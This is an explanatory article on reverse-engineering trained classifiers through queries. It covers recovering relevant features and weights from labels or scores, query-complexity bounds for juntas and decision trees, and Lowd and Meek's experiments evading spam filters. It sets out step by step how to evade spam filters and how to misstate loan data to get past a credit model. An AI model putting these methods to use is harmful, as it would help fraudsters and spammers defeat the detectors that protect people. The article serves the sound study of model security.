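# Reverse-engineering a trained classifier by querying it: how attackers recover its decision rule and the features it relies on

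## What an attacker with only query access can try to learn

Reverse-engineering a classifier by querying it means sending inputs to a trained model, recording its answers and inferring how it decides. The attacker does not see the model's code, parameters or training data. Spam filters, credit-scoring systems and commercial prediction services give outsiders some of this access because their users need the answers. Researchers call the attack model extraction or model stealing when the aim is to copy the model or recover its parameters. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) presented the earliest such attack, with spam filters in mind. Most of the literature dates from 2016 onwards, and *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) reviewed more than 100 papers on attacks and defences.

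### The model and its hidden rule

A model here is a function that takes a list of values, called features, and returns an answer. A feature might be a person's income or the number of times the word "free" occurs in an email. A classifier returns one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" and "not spam", while a regression model returns a number, such as a price. Developers train both kinds with an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the outputs fit a set of examples with known answers. The resulting function is the decision rule. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes a classifier's rule as dividing the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two regions meet and the predicted class changes.

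Take a lender who approves a loan when

3a − 2b + 0c > 6,

where a is the applicant's income, b is debt and c is age. The numbers 3, −2 and 0 are weights and 6 is the threshold. An applicant with a = 4, b = 2 and c = 30 reaches 12 − 4 = 8 and gets the loan. With the same income and age but b = 4, the sum is only 4 and the lender refuses. The application form asks for age, yet age has no effect on the decision, and nothing on the form gives that away. Lowd and Meek's linear classifiers have the same shape, a weight for each feature and one threshold, and so do many spam filters.

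The lender's rule is the target model, which the attacker can query but not inspect. A query is one input the attacker chooses and sends, together with the model's answer.

### What a single answer gives away

The most restricted form of access is label-only, where the model returns just the predicted class. From "approved", an attacker learns which side of the decision boundary an applicant is on, but not how far the applicant is from it. With two classes, each answer carries at most one bit of information.

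Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, list the richer outputs an attacker may receive: the label with a confidence score, the scores of the few most likely classes, the scores of all classes, and the logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. An attacker can learn much more from any of these scores than from the label alone. The label stays the same over large ranges of inputs, but a score usually changes whenever a feature with a non-zero weight changes, so even a query far from the boundary is informative. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that the cloud services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence values along with the class.

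A rounded probability gives the attacker more information than the decision alone but less than an exact probability. If the lender reported the chance of approval to the nearest percent, each answer would narrow the unrounded probability to a range one percentage point wide. The attacker could still detect large effects, but a feature with a very slight effect could seem to have none until the attacker changed it by a large enough amount.

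Some systems also return an explanation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists common forms, including scores that credit each feature with part of the result, similar examples, simplified stand-in models and counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input, usually the nearest one, that would receive a different decision. For example, a refused loan applicant might be told, "With a debt of 2.9 you would have got the loan." This gives the applicant a point close to the decision boundary, which they would have had to search for if the system returned only labels. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one counterfactual can be enough to recover an entire linear model, depending on how the system measures "nearest".

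Withholding scores gives only limited protection. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) cites work from 2024 on language-model services that hid their logits but let users raise or lower chosen outputs by a set amount. Researchers recovered the hidden logits by using binary search to try adjustments of different sizes, though this took more queries.

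### Four different prizes

"Stealing" a model can mean different things. In the lender's case, the attacker might want only to find the relevant features, learning that income and debt matter and age does not. Estimating the weights also shows how much extra income offsets a given debt. Copying the answers means building a substitute model that approves and refuses the same people, though it may work entirely differently inside. Recovering the parameters exactly means obtaining the values 3, −2, 0 and 6. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists other goals too, including learning a network's architecture and its training data.

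Exact recovery, taken literally, is often impossible. A lender who approved when 30a − 20b > 60 would make the same decision about every possible applicant, so an attacker who sees only approvals and refusals cannot tell that rule from the original. Neural networks have the same problem. Many use a type of artificial neuron called a ReLU, which passes positive values through and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying everything that goes into such a neuron by a positive number, and dividing everything that comes out by the same number, leaves the network's output unchanged. Jagielski and colleagues therefore treat exact extraction as a strawman for such networks. The hardest goal they consider meaningful is functional equivalence, meaning that the copy gives the same answer as the target on every input, whatever its internal parameters.

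Most attackers settle for less than a functionally equivalent copy, and researchers measure their success by fidelity, the share of inputs from a stated distribution on which substitute and target agree. If f is the target, g the substitute and D the distribution, fidelity is the probability that g(x) = f(x) when x is drawn from D. A functionally equivalent copy has a fidelity of 1 under any distribution, but the fidelity of other substitutes can depend on the distribution. A substitute that ignored debt could score very well among applicants who owe almost nothing, so high fidelity doesn't prove that the two models use the same features. For this sort of reason, Tramèr and colleagues measured agreement twice, once on data resembling the training examples and once on inputs spread evenly over the whole feature space.

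Fidelity also differs from accuracy, which compares a model's predictions with the truth. If the lender wrongly turns away people who would have repaid, a faithful copy of its model should refuse them too, while an accurate copy should approve them. Someone who wants a working credit model for their own business would prefer accuracy, but someone who wants to predict this lender's decisions, mistakes included, would aim for fidelity.

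### Why a relevant feature may be unimportant

A feature is relevant if changing it alone changes the model's answer on at least one input. *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Costa, 2017) gives this definition for features that take the value 0 or 1. An attacker can prove that a feature is relevant with a single pair of queries, but proving that it is irrelevant is much harder because the attacker must show that changing it never changes the answer on any possible input.

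A feature's importance is a matter of degree and depends on which inputs are considered. Debt is relevant to the lender's rule whoever applies, but among applicants without debts it explains none of the differences in outcome. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant. In the strict sense, which the paper calls the "global functional null", the model gives the same answer to any two inputs that differ only in that feature. This does not depend on the population the inputs come from. In other senses, a feature is irrelevant if it is not statistically associated with the outcome, if leaving it out would not worsen the best achievable predictions, or if intervening on it would not change the outcome.

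The lender's approvals can rise with age even though its rule gives age zero weight. If older applicants tend to earn more, the lender will approve them more often, and the correlation will show up in any large collection of past decisions. The rule would then fail demographic parity, a fairness criterion that requires decisions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute, without using that attribute. Past decisions reflect the applicants as much as the rule. The great advantage of choosing one's queries is that an attacker can test the rule itself, by sending the same application twice with only the age changed.

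A model can also rely on a feature that, on its own, has no correlation with the outcome. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two fair coin flips and an outcome that is 1 whenever the coins differ. Neither coin alone is correlated with the outcome, but together they determine it, so a model that predicts it perfectly has to use both.

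Even analysts who have the model and its data get conflicting importance rankings. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 features. They then applied two standard importance measures. One shuffles a feature's values and records how much the error grows, and the other retrains the model without the feature. Both put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 among the top six, but in different orders. Shuffling can also produce people who cannot exist, such as retired children, an example that *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeats from earlier work. Such impossible inputs can drastically change the result. In another of Ewald and colleagues' examples, the model computes x₁ − x₂, and x₂ is always an exact copy of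 x₁ in the data, so the model returns zero on every real input. Shuffling x₁ raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3, so the measure gives x₁ considerable importance even though it has never affected a real prediction.

Shapley values, a popular way of dividing a prediction among the features using a formula from game theory, can also mislead. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a feature relevant to a prediction can receive a value of zero while an irrelevant one receives a nonzero value. An attacker who uses importance scores to list the features a classifier relies on may therefore get the list wrong.

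A non-zero weight doesn't guarantee relevance either. For example, a classifier with three yes/no features, coded 1 and 0, might output yes when 3x + 3y + 0.5z > 2. The feature z can never change the result, because the sum without it is 0, 3 or 6. With label-only access, z is irrelevant, as Lowd and Meek say of any feature that never changes the class. If the model also returned the sum, an attacker could immediately see the effect of changing z. Whether a feature counts as relevant therefore depends partly on what the model returns.

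### Why anyone would bother

The most obvious motive for extracting a model is money. Tramèr and colleagues report that in 2016 Google let model owners charge a minimum of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, and that BigML predictions cost between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000. A customer has a reason to extract the model if doing so costs less than the fees they would otherwise pay. Extraction can also help an attacker learn about the people in the training data.

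Spammers and fraudsters want inputs that the model will misclassify. Lowd and Meek's attacker starts from the email that would sell the product best, assigns a penalty to each changed word, and looks for the alteration with the lowest total penalty that gets past the filter. This attacker doesn't need to learn the whole decision boundary, but a copy of the model helps. As Jagielski and colleagues point out, the attacker can study the copy at leisure with full access to its parameters, then use what they learn against the original.

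An attacker may also want to uncover a proprietary rule for its own sake. The textbook chapter *Reverse-Engineering Attacks (REAs) on Classifiers* gives the example of an adversary probing a military target-recognition system. A secret trading rule could also be a target, since much of its value may depend on other traders not knowing it.

Auditors use the same techniques with better intentions. *Label Forensics* (2025) describes an investigator who has label-only access to a text classifier and wants to interpret its labels. An auditor who suspects age discrimination mainly wants to know which features the classifier relies on, and a high-fidelity copy would be a poor substitute for that knowledge. The customer trying to avoid fees cares more about getting an accurate copy than about identifying features. It therefore seems a mistake to rank attacks on one scale of success without considering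 what the attacker wanted.

### What most attacks take for granted

Nearly all of this work assumes that the attacker knows the input features, which Lowd and Meek acknowledge is an idealization. Jagielski and colleagues note that an attacker can generally discover the possible labels by observing the classifier's answers, but that discovering the features is usually harder. Sometimes the owner reveals the features, as with the cloud services that Tramèr and colleagues studied, which supplied a list of features and their types. In other systems, the attacker submits a raw object, such as an email, and hidden software turns it into features. Tramèr and colleagues call these indirect queries. The lender might likewise add a credit record to the three boxes on the form, and the applicant could not vary that record at will.

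A second assumption is that the attacker can send any input. Real interfaces charge money, set limits and require a certain format. In *Label Forensics*, for example, the investigator has to write every query as a sentence. Applying to a bank two hundred times with invented incomes would raise legal and ethical problems as well as technical ones. Random inputs are also easy to spot because they tend to look nothing like legitimate ones.

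The model must also stay fixed. Treating it as a function implies this, because a function always returns the same answer to the same input. If the lender raises the threshold from 6 to 7 between two queries that differ only in age, the answer may change, and the attacker will reasonably but wrongly conclude that age matters. Many attacks make further assumptions, such as that the attacker knows the type of model or, as in Lowd and Meek's set-up, starts with one accepted and one rejected example.

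### What each kind of evidence can establish

Proofs support the broadest conclusions, provided their assumptions hold. They cover every rule in a defined class, and they can show that even methods nobody has invented yet would fail. Bshouty and Costa give an example in their account of a known lower bound. If an attacker's queries never include a particular combination of feature values, a rule that returns yes only for that combination gives the same answers as a rule that never returns yes, so no analysis of those answers can tell the two apart. A proof cannot establish, however, whether a bank's system satisfies the assumptions.

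Laboratory attacks show that a method works on a real model and real software, and the experimenter can check the result against the truth. Tramèr and colleagues could check theirs because they attacked models they had trained in their own Amazon and BigML accounts. This also weakens the evidence, since they knew what a successful answer would look like and no owner was trying to stop them.

Observing systems in use avoids the artificial setting and can show whether people infer anything when the features are uncertain, queries take time or money, and the model changes. But the owner seldom publishes the rule afterwards, so an observer may confirm that a reconstruction predicts well without knowing whether it is right about the features.

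A court record can contain testimony and documents from both sides about what particular people did, what they gained by it, and whether it broke the law. Researchers rarely get this kind of evidence. But a court record shows little about how common the conduct is, and a court can decide a case without finding out how much of the hidden rule anyone had recovered.

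## Proofs about finding the relevant features and their weights

Suppose a classifier takes 1,024 yes/no features, coded 1 and 0, and gives two inputs, x and y, different labels. At least one of the features on which x and y differ must be relevant, and an attacker can find one by binary search. *Distribution-free Junta Testing* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) sets out the standard procedure. The attacker takes half of the differing features, changes their values in x to match y, and queries the result. Since x and y have different labels, the new input must have a different label from one of them. The attacker keeps that pair, which differs in half as many features, and repeats the process.

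If x and y differ in all 1,024 features, the first query leaves 512 candidate features, the second leaves 256 and the tenth leaves one. The attacker then has two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different labels, which proves that the feature is relevant. Changing the features one at a time could take about 1,000 queries. An inconsistent answer would send the search into the wrong half, but the attacker can check the result by submitting the final pair again.

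The other 1,023 features remain undecided. To find a second relevant feature, the attacker needs a new pair of inputs that get different labels but agree on the feature already found. In Chen and colleagues' method, the attacker draws an input at random, then redraws every feature except the known relevant ones. If the two labels differ, another binary search must find a new relevant feature. If they match, the attacker draws again.

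How many queries this takes depends on the rule. Suppose that every rule using at most k features disagrees with the target on at least a fraction ε of inputs. Chen and colleagues prove that, while the attacker has found no more than k features, each new pair has at least an ε/2 chance of getting different labels. They use this to test whether a rule depends on more than k features. For k = 5 and ε = 0.1, their simplest algorithm draws up to 480 pairs (960 queries) and runs at most six binary searches of ten queries each. Most of the queries therefore go to finding pairs to search between. When the remaining features matter only for very rare inputs, ε is tiny and the attacker may never find a suitable pair.

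### How the cost grows with the number of relevant features

A k-junta is a rule that depends on at most k of its n features. *Quantum Algorithms for Learning and Testing Juntas* (Atici and Servedio, 2007) shows that any non-quantum method that can learn every k-junta well enough to be right on four-fifths of inputs needs at least a constant multiple of 2^k + log₂ n queries.

Each term has a short proof. The simplest k-juntas copy one feature, so there are n of them. Each answer carries at most one bit, so telling these rules apart takes at least log n queries, or 10 for 1,024 features. For the other term, suppose the attacker already knows which k features matter. Those features have 2^k combinations of values, and the rule could give each combination either label. An attacker who has queried fewer than half of the combinations has to guess the rest. About half of the guesses will be wrong,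 so the copy will err on roughly a quarter of inputs, which is too many.

With 1,024 features, of which k = 5 are relevant, the formula gives 32 + 10 = 42 queries. With a million features it gives only 52, so an owner gains little by hiding five relevant features among many irrelevant ones. With 1,024 features and k = 20, it gives 1,048,586 queries, nearly all of them for learning what the 20 features do in combination. At Google's 2016 minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, they would cost about $524, which an attacker might still be able to afford. At k = 30 the cost would be over $500,000.

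Bshouty and Costa sharpen these figures for attackers who want the exact rule. An attacker who may choose queries partly at random needs at least on the order of k log n + 2^k queries, or 82 at k = 5, and Bshouty and Costa describe an algorithm that comes close to this bound. A method without randomness needs at least 2^k log n queries, which is 320 at k = 5 and about 10.5 million at k = 20, because its queries must cover every combination of values on every possible set of k features.

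These bounds apply to the hardest rules with k relevant features, and many rules are much easier to recover. Take one that approves an application only if 20 yes/no conditions all hold. A random application meets all 20 about once in a million tries, so an attacker starting from nothing would need about a million queries on average to find an approved one. But Lowd and Meek let the attacker start with one example from each class. Starting from the approved application, the attacker can reverse each feature in turn and note which reversals lead to a refusal. This takes 1,024 queries, one per feature, and binary search would cut it to about 220.

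A decision tree classifies an input by testing one feature at a time, and each result determines the next test. In a tree of depth d, each input goes through at most d tests, but different inputs can go through different tests, so the whole tree can use up to 2^d − 1 features. *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon, 2019) gives a lower bound of order 2^d log n queries, where n is the number of available features. For depth 5 and 1,024 features, that is about 320 queries. The paper's randomised algorithm needs about 2^(2d) + 2^d log n queries, ignoring smaller factors, which is more than a trillion at depth 20.

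The algorithm randomly sorts the features into groups, gives all members of a group the same value, and learns the tree as though each group were one feature. With enough groups, two relevant features will rarely land in the same one. For each relevant group, the algorithm then uses about log n more queries to find the feature responsible, where n is the total number of features. It needs 8V² groups, where V is the largest possible number of relevant features. A tree of depth 5 therefore requires 8 × 31² = 7,688 groups, so grouping saves nothing on a classifier with 1,024 features but a great deal on one with millions.

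Choosing the queries also saves computing time. Atici and Servedio note that about 2^k log n random examples contain enough information to identify a k-junta, but extracting it is difficult. Simple methods try every set of k features, and 1,024 features form about nine trillion sets of five. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, the fastest known methods that rely on random examples take time that grows like n raised to a power proportional to k. If the learner can choose the inputs, the time grows only polynomially in n and 2^k. The survey mentions an important exception for rules in which raising a feature can never turn a "yes" into a "no". For these rules, simple correlations are enough to find the relevant features, provided that the examples are uniformly random. Past loan applications are not uniformly random,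 because income and age tend to rise together. Atici and Servedio give weather and financial markets as cases where people can collect examples but cannot ask for the answer to an input of their choice.

### Recovering the lender's weights from approvals and refusals

An attacker who knows which features are relevant still has to find out how much each one counts. For linear classifiers with continuous features, Lowd and Meek showed how to recover the relative weights from labels alone.

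The proofs start from a pair of inputs, called a sign witness, that differ in one feature and get different labels. The pair proves that the feature is relevant and gives the sign of its weight. The weight is positive if the approved input has the higher value for that feature and negative if it has the lower value.

The lender's rule from earlier is 3a − 2b + 0c > 6, where a is income, b is debt and c is age. Suppose an attacker knows that the rule is linear but doesn't know the numbers in it, and has seen the lender approve (4, 1, 5) and refuse (1, 1, 2). These ages are unrealistic, but the method assumes that the form accepts any values.

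The attacker begins by changing the approved application one feature at a time to match the refused one, until the lender's decision changes. The first change, lowering income from 4 to 1, gives (1, 1, 5), which the lender refuses, so income is relevant and has a positive weight.

The attacker then runs a binary search for the decision boundary, holding debt at 1 and age at 5. The lender refuses an income of 2.5, then approves 3.25 and 2.875. Each answer halves the range, and after nine queries it is less than 0.01 wide. The search converges to 8/3, where 3a − 2 is exactly 6.

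The attacker can't learn the overall scale of the weights from labels, so they can set the weight of income to 1. Raising income one unit above the boundary, to 11/3, then puts the applicant exactly 1 above the threshold. From there, the attacker raises debt until the lender refuses. The lender still approves after an increase of 1 but refuses after an increase of 2, and a binary search between them converges on 1.5. Since 1.5 units of debt cancel one unit of income, debt has a weight of −1/1.5, or −2/3. Lowd and Meek's own version moves to the refused side of the boundary, where this attacker would have to submit a debt of −0.5.

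The attacker returns to the same starting point and tries age. No change tried in either direction flips the answer, but the attacker can test only a limited range. If age counted for a hundredth as much as income, it would take a change of 100 in age to cancel one unit of income. Trying 100 up and 100 down therefore rules out any weight larger than a hundredth of income's, but not a smaller one. Lowd and Meek assume a known lower limit on the ratio between any two non-zero weights. Under that assumption, a large enough change that has no effect proves that the weight is zero.

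Only the threshold is left. At the boundary point, income was 8/3 and debt was 1, so the threshold is 8/3 − 2/3 = 2. The attacker's reconstruction is

a − (2/3)b > 2,

which is the lender's rule divided by 3. The attacker has achieved functional equivalence without ever seeing a score.

Lowd and Meek prove that this works for any linear classifier with continuous features. For any chosen ε, the attacker can find every weight to within a factor of 1 + ε, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially. Halving the error takes roughly one more query per feature. The attacker can recover the weights exactly if they know how many digits the owner used. If the attacker had known that the lender used single-digit whole numbers, an estimate of −0.66 would have been enough, because no other ratio of two such numbers lies within 0.04 of −2/3.

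A linear rule over continuous features is poorly protected even if the attacker sees only labels, though scores or counterfactual explanations would make the attack faster. The main obstacles are practical, such as a form that rejects fractional values like a debt of 2.5 or a lender that checks the applicant's income.

### Why yes/no features are harder

This method fails for yes/no features because the attacker can't adjust them by small amounts. For example, an email either contains the word "free" or it doesn't. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a yes/no feature has a sign witness is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. Here the proof would be a sign witness, which takes two queries to check. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, since a fast method for any one of them would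 give a fast method for every problem in NP.

The proof uses subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly a target t. Lowd and Meek turn the list into a classifier by using the numbers as weights and t as the threshold, then adding a feature z with a weight between 0 and 1, say 0.5. The classifier outputs yes when the total is greater than t. Adding 0.5 can change the output only if the total was exactly t, because a total of t − 1 would still fall short and a total of t + 1 was already over the threshold. So z has a sign witness only if some of the numbers add up to t.

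In the earlier example, 3x + 3y + 0.5z > 2, the feature z was irrelevant because no subset of the other two weights, 3 and 3, adds up to 2. If the owner raised the threshold to 6, z would decide the outcome whenever x and y were both 1. Anyone with a fast, general way to tell whether z matters could use it to solve the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. The problem is therefore hard even for someone who can read all the weights.

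An attacker may still be able to discover which yes/no features are relevant, because the theorem is about the worst case and subset sum is easy when the numbers are small. An attacker who has worked out the weights can check whether a feature is relevant by having a program go through them one at a time and record every total it can reach. With 1,000 whole-number weights between 0 and 100, there are at most 100,001 totals, so this takes about 100 million simple steps, which a modern computer can do quickly. The hard cases involve very large numbers, and in them the doubtful feature matters only when the others add up to exactly the threshold, so even if it is relevant, its importance will usually be close to zero.

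NP-completeness also doesn't determine how much time the worst case takes. Many researchers used to rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, needs time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential.

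This has not made subset sum easier, and the best algorithms for it still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that translating subset sum into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the new method to help. The method also has no practical effect on 3-SAT for now. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

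The P versus NP question, whether NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time, was still open in December 2026, when Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). The bounds on learning k-juntas and decision trees don't depend on the answer, because they apply to the number of queries and would hold even for an attacker with unlimited computing power.

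### Getting past a classifier without learning all of it

A spammer doesn't need most of this knowledge, because finding a fairly small change that gets a message past the filter is much easier than working out which features are relevant.

With continuous features and a linear rule, the attacker needs to change only one feature, the one with the most weight per unit of cost. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 4, who is willing to lie and counts the risk of a lie as its cost. Overstating income by one unit adds 3 points at a cost of 2, while understating debt by one unit adds 2 points at a cost of 1. The applicant does best to understate the debt by slightly more than 1 and leave the income alone.

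For yes/no features, Lowd and Meek assume that every changed word is equally undesirable to the attacker. The attacker starts from a legitimate email that passes the filter and lists how it differs from the ideal spam. The algorithm undoes each difference if the email still passes without it. It also replaces two differences with a single new one if the result still passes. It stops when neither step works. Lowd and Meek prove that the resulting email differs from the ideal spam by at most twice as many changes as are needed to pass the filter.

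To see why, suppose the best email changes 10 words and the attacker's changes 21, with no words in common. Undoing any one of the 21 gets the email blocked, so 20 of them are not enough. If those 20 are split into ten pairs, the average pair must contribute less than a tenth of the change in score that the email needs to get through. But the ten changes in the best email are enough together, so at least one of them contributes a tenth or more. The attacker could replace the weakest pair with that single change, so the algorithm would not have stopped. The same reasoning rules out any final result with more than twice the minimum number of changes.

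*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the idea beyond linear rules. It requires only that one of the two classes be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two members stays inside the class. Linear classifiers qualify, as do anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere and flag the rest. The number of queries needed to recover the whole boundary can grow exponentially with the number of features, but the number needed to find a way past it with only small changes to the input often doesn't.

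Their simplest method applies when the flagged class is convex and the cost is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature. The attacker starts from the ideal input, which the classifier flags, and picks a cost C. For each feature, the attacker sends two queries that change only that feature, one raising it and one lowering it by as much as C allows. If the classifier flags all of these inputs, convexity guarantees that it also flags every input with a lower cost, so the attacker needs a higher C. If the classifier doesn't flag one of them, the attacker has found an input that evades it and tries a lower C.

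The attack takes few queries. Suppose there are 20 features and the attacker knows the size of the smallest change that evades the classifier only to within a factor of 1,024. Seven rounds of at most 40 queries, 280 in all, are enough to find a change within 10% of that minimum. Nelson and colleagues also give a faster version and prove that, in the worst case, any method needs at least as many queries as there are features. The attacker ends up with one near-minimal change that evades the classifier, but learns very little about the rest of the decision boundary.

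The result depends on how the attacker measures changes to the input they want to send. If they use straight-line distance, evading a convex flagged class can again take exponentially many queries. Nelson and colleagues also concede that their attacker is not very discreet. All the queries spread out from the input the attacker really wants to send, so their purpose is fairly easy to guess.

### A test on spam filters

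Lowd and Meek tried their yes/no method on two linear spam filters, which they trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. The messages yielded almost 290,000 features. One filter was a naive Bayes model, which combines the evidence from each word as if words occurred independently. The other was a maximum entropy model, which fits all the weights together. Both filters wrongly flagged 10% of the legitimate mail in the test set.

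The simulated attacker did not know the full list of features and chose words from one of three lists. For each filter and list, Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times, starting each time from one spam email and one legitimate email. They used a faster version of the algorithm with the same factor-2 guarantee.

| Words the attacker could use | Filter | Median queries | Median words changed | Median cost compared with the minimum |
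|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 261,000 | 23 | 1.136 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 119,000 | 10 | 1.167 |
| 1,000 most frequent words | Naive Bayes | 25,000 | 34 | 1.105 |
| 1,000 most frequent words | Maximum entropy | 10,000 | 12 | 1.108 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 31 | 1.120 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 9,000 | 12 | 1.158 |

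The proof allows a disguise to change up to 100% more words than the minimum, but the typical one changed only 10% to 17% more, and the worst changed 50% more. A thousand random words worked almost as well as a dictionary and required less than a tenth of the queries. The maximum entropy filter was easier to fool because it had more features with large weights, so a few well-chosen words had more effect.

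The algorithm needs many queries. At one email per second, 261,000 queries would take three days, and the longest run needed almost 6.5 million. Lowd and Meek considered these numbers reasonable and suggested sending queries in parallel. They had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse rather than to use few queries, and expected that an attacker who knew something about spam could succeed with far fewer.

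The medians also exclude runs in which the attack could not start because the attacker found no sign witness. This happened in 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy. At this stage the attacker could only swap words between the bodies of the two emails, and in the failed runs, features outside the body determined the label regardless of the swaps. Lowd and Meek thought that changing the subject line or starting from a different pair of emails would probably solve the problem, but they reported no test of either.

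## Experiments that read linear models and decision trees from their scores

Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed thousands of queries partly because each answer was only "spam" or "not spam". When a model also returns a number, each query gives the attacker an equation, and the attacker can recover all the weights of a linear model with about one query per feature.

### Solving for the weights

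A linear regression model multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. With d features there are d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them all, provided no query is redundant. For example, an attacker couldn't find the weight of debt from loan applications that differed only in income.

Many classifiers return a probability instead of the sum. Logistic regression, one of the most popular, computes a sum z and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The attacker can recover z by taking the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The problem is then the same as for linear regression.

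Suppose the lender uses logistic regression with log-odds of 3a − 2b − 6 and reports the exact probability of approval. The lender approves when the probability is above one half, which gives the same rule as before. The attacker sends four applications, written as (income, debt, age):

- (0, 0, 0) has log-odds of −6, which is the constant.
- (1, 0, 0) has log-odds of −3, so one unit of income adds 3.
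- (0, 1, 0) has log-odds of −8, so one unit of debt subtracts 2.
- (0, 0, 1) has log-odds of −6, so age adds nothing.

The label-only attack on this lender used nine queries for its first binary search alone, and it couldn't recover the scale of the weights. With scores, the attacker can recover that scale because larger weights produce more extreme probabilities. The attacker gets the parameters themselves, which also identify the relevant features.

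This depends on the model being linear. If age counted only for applicants with debts above 5, the four answers would not change, and the attacker would wrongly dismiss age. A fifth query, such as (4, 6, 50), can test the assumption. The recovered formula predicts log-odds of −6 for that query, so any other answer would show that the formula is wrong. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, equation solving takes one to four queries per parameter, depending on the type of model, which the attacker has to know.

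### What rounding hides

The four probabilities in the example are about 0.0025, 0.047, 0.0003 and 0.0025, which round to 0.00, 0.05, 0.00 and 0.00 at two decimals. A reported 0.00 means only that the log-odds are below about −5.3. The attacker can't tell −6 from −8, so debt, like age, appears to have no effect.

The attacker can get around this by choosing applications closer to the decision boundary, where the probability is near one half and changes fastest. A change of 0.1 in the log-odds moves the probability by about 0.025 there, but by only 0.00025 when the log-odds are −6.

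By varying income over a few queries, the attacker finds that the lender reports 0.50 at (2, 0, 0). Raising income to 3 gives 0.95, or log-odds of 2.94. Raising debt to 1 instead gives 0.12, or log-odds of −1.99. The estimated weights, 2.94 and −1.99, are close to the true 3 and −2 even though every answer had only two decimals. The attacker can change age by a much larger amount. If the lender still reports 0.50 at an age of 100, the log-odds at both ages are within about 0.02 of zero, so the weight of age can't be larger than 0.0004 in either direction.

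### Tests on logistic models

Tramèr and colleagues tried equation solving on logistic regression models that they had trained on six two-class data sets, with up to 112 features. They used d + 1 random queries for a model with d features, which came to 41 on average and 113 at most. Every copy agreed with its target on all the inputs they tested, and the probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. An attacker needs the same number of queries whether the owner trained the model on a hundred records or on millions.

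With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, but each query returns a probability for every class, so it provides several equations. The attacker can solve them with ordinary training software, which adjusts the copy's parameters until its probabilities match the target's. For a five-class model of census data with 530 unknown parameters, 530 queries produced a copy that agreed with the target on every tested input. Half as many gave 99.96% agreement on test data. Small neural networks were harder to copy because the software can settle on parameters that fit only approximately. One network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries to reach 99.96% agreement.

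Extracting a copy of a model can reduce the number of queries that other attacks need. Earlier researchers had reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model's training data, using about 20,600 queries per person. Tramèr and colleagues extracted an approximate copy of the model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed all 40 people's faces from the copy. Attacking the original directly would have taken about 20 times as many queries.

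### Finding the splits in a decision tree

In a decision tree, all inputs that reach the same endpoint, called a leaf, get the same answer. The score is therefore constant within a region and jumps at its edge, so it gives attackers no useful equation to solve. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the score to identify the leaf, in a method they called path-finding. BigML calculated each leaf's confidence value from the training examples in it, so two leaves that predicted the same class often had different confidence values.

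Suppose the lender switches to a tree that refuses anyone with an income of 3 or less, with confidence 0.91. Above that income, it approves debts of up to 2, with confidence 0.88, and refuses larger ones, with confidence 0.77. An application with income 4, debt 1 and age 30 comes back as "approved, 0.88". The attacker then changes only the income, trying the lowest and highest values on the form, 0 and 10. The answer at 10 is the same, but at 0 it is "refused, 0.91", so the tree must have an income threshold between 0 and 4. A binary search finds that it is 3. Doing the same with debt finds the threshold of 2 and the third leaf, "refused, 0.77".

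The application gets the same answer with age set to either end of its range. If every leaf has a different identifier, this proves that no test on the path to the current leaf involves age, because any such test would send one end of the range to a different leaf. The attacker repeats the procedure from an application in each new leaf until no new leaves appear. If age makes no difference at any leaf, the tree never uses it. An attacker who sees only labels would find it very hard to prove that the tree ignores age.

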